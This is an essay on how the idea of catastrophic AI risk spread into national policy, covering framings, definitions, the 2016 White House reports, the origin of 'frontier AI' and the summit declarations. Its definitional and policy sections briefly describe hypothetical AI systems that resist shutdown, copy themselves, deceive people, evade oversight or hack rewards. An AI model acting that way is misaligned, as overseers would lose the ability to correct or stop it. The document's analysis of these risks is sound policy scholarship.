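# Why the idea of catastrophic AI risk spread slowly into national AI policy

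## What is the catastrophic-risk framing, and how can we tell whether a government has adopted it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of a country's power and payment systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, traces the idea to three founders of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Governments paid it little attention for decades, but from 2023 they wrote it into summit declarations, assigned new state bodies to study it and put parts of it into law. Several backed away in 2025, and the idea came back in 2026.

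To follow that history, a reader needs to recognise the idea in an official document and tell whether a government has acted on it or only talked about it.

### Framings, and the rivals of this one

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). He wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, so that the description favours one definition of the problem, one cause, one moral judgement and one remedy. His example was cold war news coverage, in which American journalists picked out a distant civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

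A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of people preferred the programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Similarly, an AI model can be presented to a minister as an export, a threat to job applicants or a potential weapon, and that choice does much to determine which ministry handles it.

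The catastrophic-risk framing is the view that the most capable AI models could cause large-scale harm because their abilities may exceed what anyone can understand or control. Responsibility falls first on the few companies that build these models. The proposed remedies are testing before release, safeguards, reporting of dangerous incidents and, for some advocates, limits on development itself.

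The most widespread competing framing is economic growth. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies, found that every country it examined presents AI as a route to development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. In this framing, the problem is falling behind, the remedy is investment, and risk is secondary. When the strategies discuss safety, they mostly mean near-term harms.

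The jobs framing is similar to the growth framing but focuses on workers, and it leads to retraining and help with finding work. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the committees that American states set up to advise on AI, and found that they treated the workforce and the economy as a theme in every sector. The committees discussed benefits in far more depth than risks, and the risks they raised included privacy, over-reliance and job losses.

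A third rival framing concerns rights and discrimination. Its typical case is a biased or unexplained decision about a job or a public benefit, and its remedies are explanation, appeal and audit. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights fits this framing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the Blueprint's principles as safety, protection from discrimination, privacy, notice and access to a human alternative.

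The national-security framing overlaps most with the catastrophic one. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that catastrophic dangers are overlooked between the debates about bias and human extinction. It urged defence and security officials to address AI-accelerated biological weapons, financial meltdowns and accidental exchanges of weapons. The two framings differ in emphasis, however, because security ministries tend to look for an attacker, and there is none when an AI system escapes its own developer's control.

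Each of these descriptions can crowd out the others. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. It argues that all three narratives treat the future as more or less fixed, and so narrow the range of policies that seem worth discussing. Three texts are weak evidence about whole movements, and governments mix framings more than manifestos do. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, covered both safety and civil rights. For most governments, the useful question is how much weight they give the catastrophic framing relative to the others.

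### The terms

CNAS distinguishes catastrophic from existential risk by how well states could respond, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, while an existential event defeats every state's response and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It would be a catastrophe if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed half a million people before health services contained it. It would be an existential event if AI systems that nobody could switch off took over the resources people need to live, and humanity died out.

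Definitions of catastrophic risk differ widely in how much harm they require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Definitions of existential risk also differ. A 2022 act of Congress on global catastrophes limited the term to human extinction (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*), while Chin also includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

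Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model on its release in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. Lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold, so SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same figure as part of its test.

Misuse, which Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might have a model write software that locks a hospital's computers for ransom.

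Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent running a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and defeat each attempt to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, and a passive form, in which people hand it over. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

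Lawmakers do not agree on what "loss of control" means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions from laws, bills and expert reports and found no common one. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but the definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily require this. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that behave contrary to their instructions, so read literally, it might cover a customer-service bot that disobeys. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage but which people can still contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe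 as extinction. Without a scale like this, they warn, officials may raise alarms over minor failures and the public may stop believing warnings about major ones.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors, with little or no human work. For example, a team of AI agents might invent a better training method, and the model trained that way might find the next improvement sooner, and so on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how such a loop could run through better code and chip designs, better training data, or many AI systems dividing the work among themselves. A programmer at an AI company who asks a model to fix a bug is also getting research help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such help from recursive self-improvement by whether the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

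In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI on work, institutions and human autonomy. According to Chin, the EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Searching European law only for the word "catastrophic" will therefore miss most of the relevant material.

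### Five levels of adoption

A government can take up the framing at any of five levels, each of which commits it to more than the one before.

1. Mention: a minister or a strategy names the danger, and nothing follows from it.
2. Definition: an official text fixes what the danger is, as Congress did for existential risk in 2022.
3. Institution: the state gives a body the mandate and staff to study the danger, as Britain did with what is now its AI Security Institute.
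4. Voluntary commitment: companies make public promises about managing the danger, as they did at the Seoul summit in 2024.
5. Binding duty: the law obliges developers to act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists what SB 53 demands: published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

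A mention in a speech is weak evidence that a government has adopted the framing, because it commits the government to almost nothing. The speaker may be addressing only that day's audience, and a successor can drop the subject without repealing anything. Entman made the related point that many sentences in a text do no framing, and that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone's thinking. If a speech names extinction as a danger and then announces a fund for data centres, its remedy fits an economic-growth framing.

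Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that policymakers' attention can swing dramatically to a new problem, while policy may change only when they are both willing and able to solve it. Prabhakar and colleagues allow for this gap in their comparison of seven countries and the EU. They ask what testing each government requires, who is responsible, whether it controls access to models and whether anyone must report incidents, rather than whether it worries about misuse.

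The levels measure commitment, not quality. Prabhakar and colleagues score the detail of a rule separately from its legal force, since a voluntary guide can be precise and a statute vague. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, yet it sets no fines for private companies. Governments also don't have to move through the levels in order. Wording can also mislead, since a law can cover the most capable models without using the word "frontier". All of this concerns written policy, not whether anyone enforces it.

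### Four periods and a test

| Period | Direction | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Little uptake | India's 2018 strategy emphasises inclusive growth; the White House's 2022 blueprint emphasises rights; Congress defines existential risk in 2022, but for hazards of every kind |
| 2023–2024 | Rapid uptake | 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden issues Executive Order 14110 (2023); companies make the Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Act enters into force (2024) |
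| 2025 | Retreat | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; the United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration; both rename their AI safety institutes |
| 2026 | Return | California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act take effect in January; Executive Order 14409 brings part of the framing back to Washington |

"Slowly" describes this record only in part. Governments signed a declaration on the subject nearly six decades after Good's 1965 essay on machines that could design better machines, but only a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is quick by the standards of diplomacy. After that, the main puzzle is why governments' positions on the risk have been unstable.

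The periods are also less uniform than a table makes them look. In 2024, at the height of the uptake, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, in the middle of the retreat. South Korea enacted its law in January 2025, the month in which Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. So the retreat of 2025 was strongest in declarations, executive orders and the names of institutions, while legislation continued. Part of the return in 2026 consists of earlier laws taking effect.

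Any explanation of the delay therefore has to fit all four periods and the differences between countries. Uncertain evidence could explain why officials ignored catastrophic risk before 2023, but the evidence was still uncertain when 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration that year. An explanation based on uncertainty must also identify what changed in 2023 and again in 2025. The American election of 2024 accounts for the reversal in Washington, but not for the long silence before 2023 or the different course that Brussels and Seoul took.

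The test has limits because the countries are few and watch one another, so their choices are not independent. One cause may also have held the framing back for decades while another determined the year it entered policy, in which case each has to explain something the other cannot.

### Epistemic communities and policy windows

Two ideas from political science help make these explanations testable. The first is the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who shape policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines its members as sharing values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge and a practical policy goal. In Haas's account, officials turn to these experts when they face a problem too technical for them to judge, such as damage to the ozone layer. The experts interpret the problem and so help officials decide what their country's interests are. If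 members of the network then gain positions inside ministries and international bodies, their views can remain influential after that first consultation.

Haas also argued that this influence is limited and depends on the distribution of power between states. One of the studies Haas introduces, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. The concept is also hard to apply to AI, because an epistemic community is defined partly by shared beliefs about causes, and researchers who expect a loss of control disagree about causes with those who dismiss it. Officials may be hearing from rival communities, or from one community and its critics.

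A policy window is a short period when change is possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book described three streams that flow more or less separately. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the problem stream as the issues competing for attention, the policy stream as ideas and possible solutions, and the political stream as the political conditions that affect what reaches the agenda. When a window opens, committed individuals whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can join the three. In *Who Is a Stream?* (2015), Mukherjee and Howlett ask which groups of people make up each stream, with epistemic communities among the candidates.

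Kingdon's policy windows can close as well as open, which makes the idea appealing as an explanation for why adoption of the catastrophic-risk framing rose in 2023 and fell in 2025. But the idea is easy to misuse, because anyone can claim after a law has passed that a window must have been open. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that scholars use Kingdon's terms without consistent definitions. The claim that a window opened is informative only if we can identify what opened it, such as an election, an accident or a new product, separately from the policy that followed.

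## How did the idea travel from researchers to governments before the first summit?

In October 2016, seven years before the first AI Safety Summit, White House officials described in a public report how superintelligent machines might drive humanity to extinction, but concluded that the prospect should have little effect on policy. Researchers had therefore brought the idea to a government early, but officials began to give it weight only in 2021 in Britain, and in 2023 in Washington and Brussels.

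### From *Superintelligence* to the White House

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI system far better than people at most intellectual work would have reasons to gain resources and to keep anyone from switching it off, because both would help it achieve whatever goal it had. Its makers would therefore need to get its goals right before it became that capable. The worry soon spread beyond philosophy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", also in 2014.

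In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter with a research agenda attached. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial and proposed no limits on development, so researchers who thought extinction from AI was far-fetched could sign it too.

The White House science office gave these researchers an opening in 2016. It held workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and invited public comments, which drew 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected the ones about safety and long-term outcomes in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics:

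- scalable oversight: keeping a system on course when people can check only a little of what it does;
- interruptibility: removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it;
- reward hacking: preventing a system from scoring well through unintended shortcuts, such as causing problems so that it can solve them;
- value learning: working out what people want when they don't behave consistently.

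Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to learn to try to break their own systems, a common habit in computer security. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding. Huw Price of Cambridge reminded officials that I. J. Good had once compared the economic value of an "ultraintelligent" machine with that of the economist John Maynard Keynes.

The same officials also heard from sceptics with more standing in the field. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main society, reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospects for superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. Sven Koenig, writing for a computing society's AI group, said superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels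 and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that people who fear rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. Bostrom's argument doesn't assume this, because it concerns what a system does in pursuit of a goal. But officials without time to read the book had good reason to follow the professional societies.

### What the official papers concluded

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) largely followed them. The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, described the argument fairly, saying that recursive self-improvement could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It set the scenario aside for two reasons. It judged that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, was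 decades away at the earliest, and that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It concluded that the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and to fund research on longer-term ones.

The council's main argument, that governments should adopt much the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, depended on general AI being decades away. If it is, waiting does little harm, and a government can watch for signs of its approach. The council discussed doing this through repeated expert surveys and lists of milestones. If general AI is closer, the two sets of policies differ, because limits on training powerful models make sense only if the fears are justified. The council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely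 by 2040, and it noted that expert estimates ran from 2030 to centuries away. But it also recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, guessing that general AI was "three decades, five decades" away and saying he had told national security staff to worry more about nearer dangers.

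The computer scientist Bill Hibbard guessed in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials had played down AI's importance to avoid alarming the public. That is possible, but the council's stated reason, a long wait, matches what the professional societies had told it.

A companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, gave the researchers more of what they wanted. NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and its plan included a short passage on long-term safety. The passage called for research on systems that monitor themselves for drift from their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during testing, and values that persist when a system modifies itself. This is the best-documented step of the early period because the footnotes cite the 2015 open letter, a 2016 paper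 by researchers at Google and elsewhere called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

The next landmark was a meeting that the Future of Life Institute organised in January 2017. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which the institute prepared for the meeting, covered subjects from decision theory to the ethics of infinite populations. The meeting's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute opened for signature. They went further than the 2015 letter by mentioning catastrophic and existential risks and recommending precautions in proportion to the expected harm.

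Britain was the first of the governments discussed here to say that it took the danger seriously, in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. The strategy refers to "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", and "non-aligned" is the researchers' own term for a system whose goals do not match what people want. The last two of the ten actions at the end of the governance chapter concern this risk. One makes the Office for AI responsible for coordinating the assessment of long-term safety across government. The other promises work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

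This gave an office a task but fell well short of creating an institution with its own mandate and staff. It was also a small part of a strategy meant to make Britain an "AI and science superpower". In the same chapter, the government promised the most "pro-innovation" system of AI governance in the world and placed no duty on developers. The drafters credited the AI Council, a group of outside experts, with a key role in the strategy. That credit covers the whole document, so any link between particular researchers and the sentence on general AI is an inference.

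Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he wrote that American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never included societal collapse among the risks of AI. This is wrong as written for the United States, since the council discussed extinction directly. Britain's 2021 strategy is another counterexample from the same years. The claim fits the Commission better, because its 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Kayser-Bril is also right about emphasis in 2016, since the council mentioned extinction to explain why it would not act on it.

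Kayser-Bril's larger argument is that AI companies most likely promoted the idea of existential risk in 2023 to draw attention away from discrimination and other present harms, but the article offers no direct evidence of intent. Earlier history complicates this explanation, because academics and small non-profits had been pressing the same idea on governments for at least seven years, though OpenAI was already doing so in 2016.

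### The channels

University centres supplied the arguments and many of the people. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk both studied catastrophic risks in general, including AI. They also had practical links to government. Cambridge researchers, for example, produced a report with the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory, though its subject was how a society keeps its access to reliable information in a crisis rather than catastrophic AI risk.

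Think tanks turned the arguments into advice, often through public consultations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, answered a White House request in March 2022. GCRI (2022) quoted and agreed with the government's 2016 research plan, which had called value alignment an open research problem. Advocates had helped get value alignment into the plan, and other advocates could now cite it as precedent. Such submissions are public, but there is usually no public record of whether anyone acted on them.

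Philanthropic money paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises officials on AI and security. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million, a sum that became public in 2024. These grants show who could afford to hire researchers and hold meetings, but they aren't evidence that any minister changed position as a result. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mentions in passing the field's appeal to grantmakers and its leaders' growing influence with policymakers, but doesn't measure either.

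In 2022 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funds, began a fellowship that pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics soon objected to the arrangement. The placements are documented, but their effect is harder to see. Fellows can brief senators or draft clauses, but offices rarely disclose who wrote what. Fellows hired to work on AI may also hold any view on whether it could cause human extinction.

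For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. All worked on AI or biotechnology. Many were sceptical of governments' ability to cope, and one person who wrote AI policy did not know what the response would be to a sudden large-scale crisis involving AI. Nathan and Hyams recruited through trusted contacts and those contacts' networks, so the 16 probably knew more about the subject than a typical official. Even so, their answers suggest that some people in government had already heard the argument.

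### Spring 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the same argument a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second prominent letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. As Bareis and colleagues quote it, the letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk and many AI researchers signed it, but no leading company paused.

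Company leaders then met heads of government. In early May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden joined them briefly. On 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding.

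The statement shows that the subject came up, but not who raised it or whether the executives changed Sunak's mind. The government had announced the taskforce in April, before the meeting, so the meeting can't have prompted it.

Six days later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second statement of the spring, a single sentence that asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the same three companies signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bareis and colleagues record that in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning almost word for word to the European Parliament, one of the best-documented steps in the idea's spread.

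Governments responded very differently to the two texts, perhaps because of what they asked for. The March letter called for a specific and demanding remedy, which no government adopted. The May sentence named a problem and left the remedy open, so a politician could repeat it and then recommend almost anything. Kayser-Bril points out that moments after repeating it, von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

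Officials had also changed their view of the timing that the White House relied on in 2016. In *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, the UK Government acknowledged that the models' abilities had appeared faster than it expected. Eight outside experts with differing views commented on the paper. They included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about it. The paper carries a notice that it represents neither government policy nor the reviewers' views.

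### How "frontier AI" became an official term

The phrase "frontier AI" in the paper's title was then only a few months old as a policy term. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blogger's search of dictionaries and news and research databases, found scattered uses from 2018, several of them in Chinese sources. China's science minister, for instance, spoke that year of training experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In those uses "frontier" meant only "advanced" and did not suggest danger.

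Two papers published in 2023 proposed ways to manage severe risks from AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, argued that developers should test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use them harmfully. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, a few of them from OpenAI, defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. It argued that these models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread. Its proposals included safety standards, reporting to regulators and ways to enforce compliance.

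Four days later Anderljung and two colleagues reworded the definition in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, so that a frontier model was one with abilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". In September the British government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name with the same phrase. Making Science Public sets the texts side by side, and the match is too close for coincidence. How the phrase reached the ministry has to be inferred, but shared authors, a briefing or an official who had read the post could each explain it. The Taskforce later grew into Britain's AI Safety Institute.

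Some critics traced the term to the industry. Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of responsible innovation who took part in the summit, wrote that OpenAI had coined it and that the government had let companies set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, replied that most of the July paper's authors were not from OpenAI and that the phrase was probably older. Databases do contain earlier uses. But OpenAI helped to define and spread the phrase by publishing the paper on its own website and, later that month, founding the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

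Others objected to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argued that Americans have long used frontier language to excuse land grabs and imperial expansion, and that it could also excuse exploitation by AI companies. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people working in AI policy, acknowledged the term's colonial overtones but noted that it was well received in Washington and that industry had settled on it.

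The word "frontier" stayed in use, but its official meaning changed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* uses a definition from the British government's papers for the 2024 Seoul summit. That definition depends only on capability and no longer mentions danger, so a company can advertise a frontier model without conceding that it threatens anyone.

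## What did the summit declarations say, and how did their wording change?

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". None of the later summit declarations repeated the word "catastrophic". In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed the fourth summit's New Delhi declaration, which also omits the word "safety". Twenty-six of the original 28 countries endorsed both declarations.

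All the summit texts are public. The UK government published the first as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains the three texts from South Korea. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris text and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi text, both with lists of signatories.

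| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the meeting | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Title of the text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI for people and the planet | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
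| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Who held back | None of those attending | China | United States, Britain | The United States, Britain and China all signed |
| Catastrophic harm | Possible, by intent or accident | Leaders: nothing; ministers: "severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
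| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Ministers: models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing | Developers should test for safety | Ministers: outside evaluations, and thresholds for severe risk | Nothing on dangerous abilities | Shared tools and benchmarks, all voluntary |
| Economic development | Help for poorer countries to build AI capacity | Inclusivity is one of three goals | The first priority | The main subject |

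Sources differ on the number of signatories, partly because countries can join late. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later.

### From "catastrophic" to "severe"

The Bletchley sentence about catastrophe appears in a text that also covers human rights, bias, privacy and food security. The signatories attributed the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", language that researchers had been bringing to officials since 2016. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of the strongest models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing,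 and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The signatories accepted no limit on what companies could build, and they asked countries to consider "pro-innovation" regulation, a phrase Britain had used in its 2021 strategy.

According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group met on the second day, and its members (ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies) backed closer work on testing between governments and developers. China had signed the declaration the day before but was not in this group.

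Six months later in Seoul, the leaders' declaration named safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and did not describe a disaster. The ministers' statement, issued the next day, gave the most detailed account of dangerous AI from any of the four summits. The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with the milder "severe", but they described the dangers much more precisely. They recognised that a model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley declaration had referred only vaguely to "issues of control".

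They also agreed to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this a first step towards global standards.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to set them. Its one short paragraph on safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the companies' voluntary commitments, and promises to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. I think the lapse of the thresholds plan is the clearest loss in the series, because the plan was work with a deadline, while changes of tone are open to interpretation.

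In the New Delhi declaration, "security" replaced "safety". The declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of understanding "potential security aspects", and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft, circulated nine days before the summit, that already has the security paragraph in its final form, so any bargaining over that paragraph happened earlier.

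### What each host wanted

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain also co-chaired the second summit with South Korea, which helps explain why the risk language remained even though that summit had a neutral name and broader goals.

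France had other aims, such as attracting interest and investment in its AI sector, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Paris statement's list of priorities opens with access to AI and the digital divide, and goes on to jobs and energy use. India wanted to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Its summit was the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The summit's seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, included skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth.

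France dropped "Safety" from the summit's name before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Both the leaders and the ministers at Seoul referred to the coming "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, almost six months before the vote. The election may well have affected the Paris text, but the hosts' priorities had already shifted.

### Two refusals in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, and told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the administration's four priorities:

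- keep American AI technology the global standard;
- avoid excessive regulation;
- remove ideological bias from AI;
- make AI's growth good for workers.

"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said (The Washington Times, 2025). He said that building power stations and chip factories would win it. In Entman's terms, Vance offered a different problem, excessive caution, and a different remedy. He did not deny that AI has dangers, and Hodges (2025), in the admiring opinion piece *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his concession that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

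The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The speech is the best evidence of its reasons, along with reports, cited in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, that American officials disliked the statement's wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". If those reports are right, the objection had little to do with catastrophic risk, which the statement barely addresses.

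Britain, by contrast, said it did not sign because the declaration did too little. The minister Baroness Twycross wrote to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (Twycross 2025). A government spokesperson had used the same words in February. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States, saying "This isn't about the US."

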